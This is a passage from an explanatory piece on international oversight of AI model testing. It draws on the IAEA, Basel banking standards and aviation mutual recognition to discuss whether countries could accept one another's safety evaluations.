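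National regulators, not the IAEA, license nuclear reactors. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites and reports serious breaches of its safeguards to the Security Council. An international AI body modeled on this system would therefore have the power to inspect, but national governments would still make decisions about releasing models.

### Accepting another country's tests

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts tests that another has run. The EU and the United States already do this for most inspections of medicine factories. If six countries each spent 20 business days testing Northmere's model, one after another, the company would wait 120 business days, or about half a year. The wait would fall to 20 business days if they all accepted one country's tests.

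Banking supervision offers a model for overseeing AI internationally without a global regulator. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) describes how the Basel Committee sets standards for banks and national supervisors apply them, and proposes a similar arrangement for AI. Bodies such as the EU AI Office and UK AISI would use a shared reporting format and recognise one another's work. The Basel Committee's experience of revising its standards several times is also useful for AI, where tests go out of date quickly.

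Recognizing another country's AI tests depends on trust, which can fail. Aviation regulators often rely on one another's approval of aircraft, but after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the European regulator insisted on its own review before letting the aircraft fly again. AI developers could also choose to be tested in the most lenient country. To discourage this, countries could repeat a random sample of one another's tests and stop accepting results from an institute that missed obvious dangers.

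Some tests will not transfer well between countries. A model is about as good at finding software flaws in Nairobi as in Oslo, but safeguards that work in English may fail in Swahili. The UN panel's brief on capacity building therefore recommends that countries test models in their own languages. Other governments also cannot judge results from the classified American benchmark unless the US government shares the method with them.

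Britain and Norway took a small step towards shared testing on 12 November, when they signed a nonbinding letter of intent for Norway's national AI hub to work more closely with UK AISI on evaluating models, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026). The letter does not oblige either country to accept the other's results. Britain also wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, so discussions there could show whether the two governments will agree on how to test models, even if neither will accept a shared inspector.
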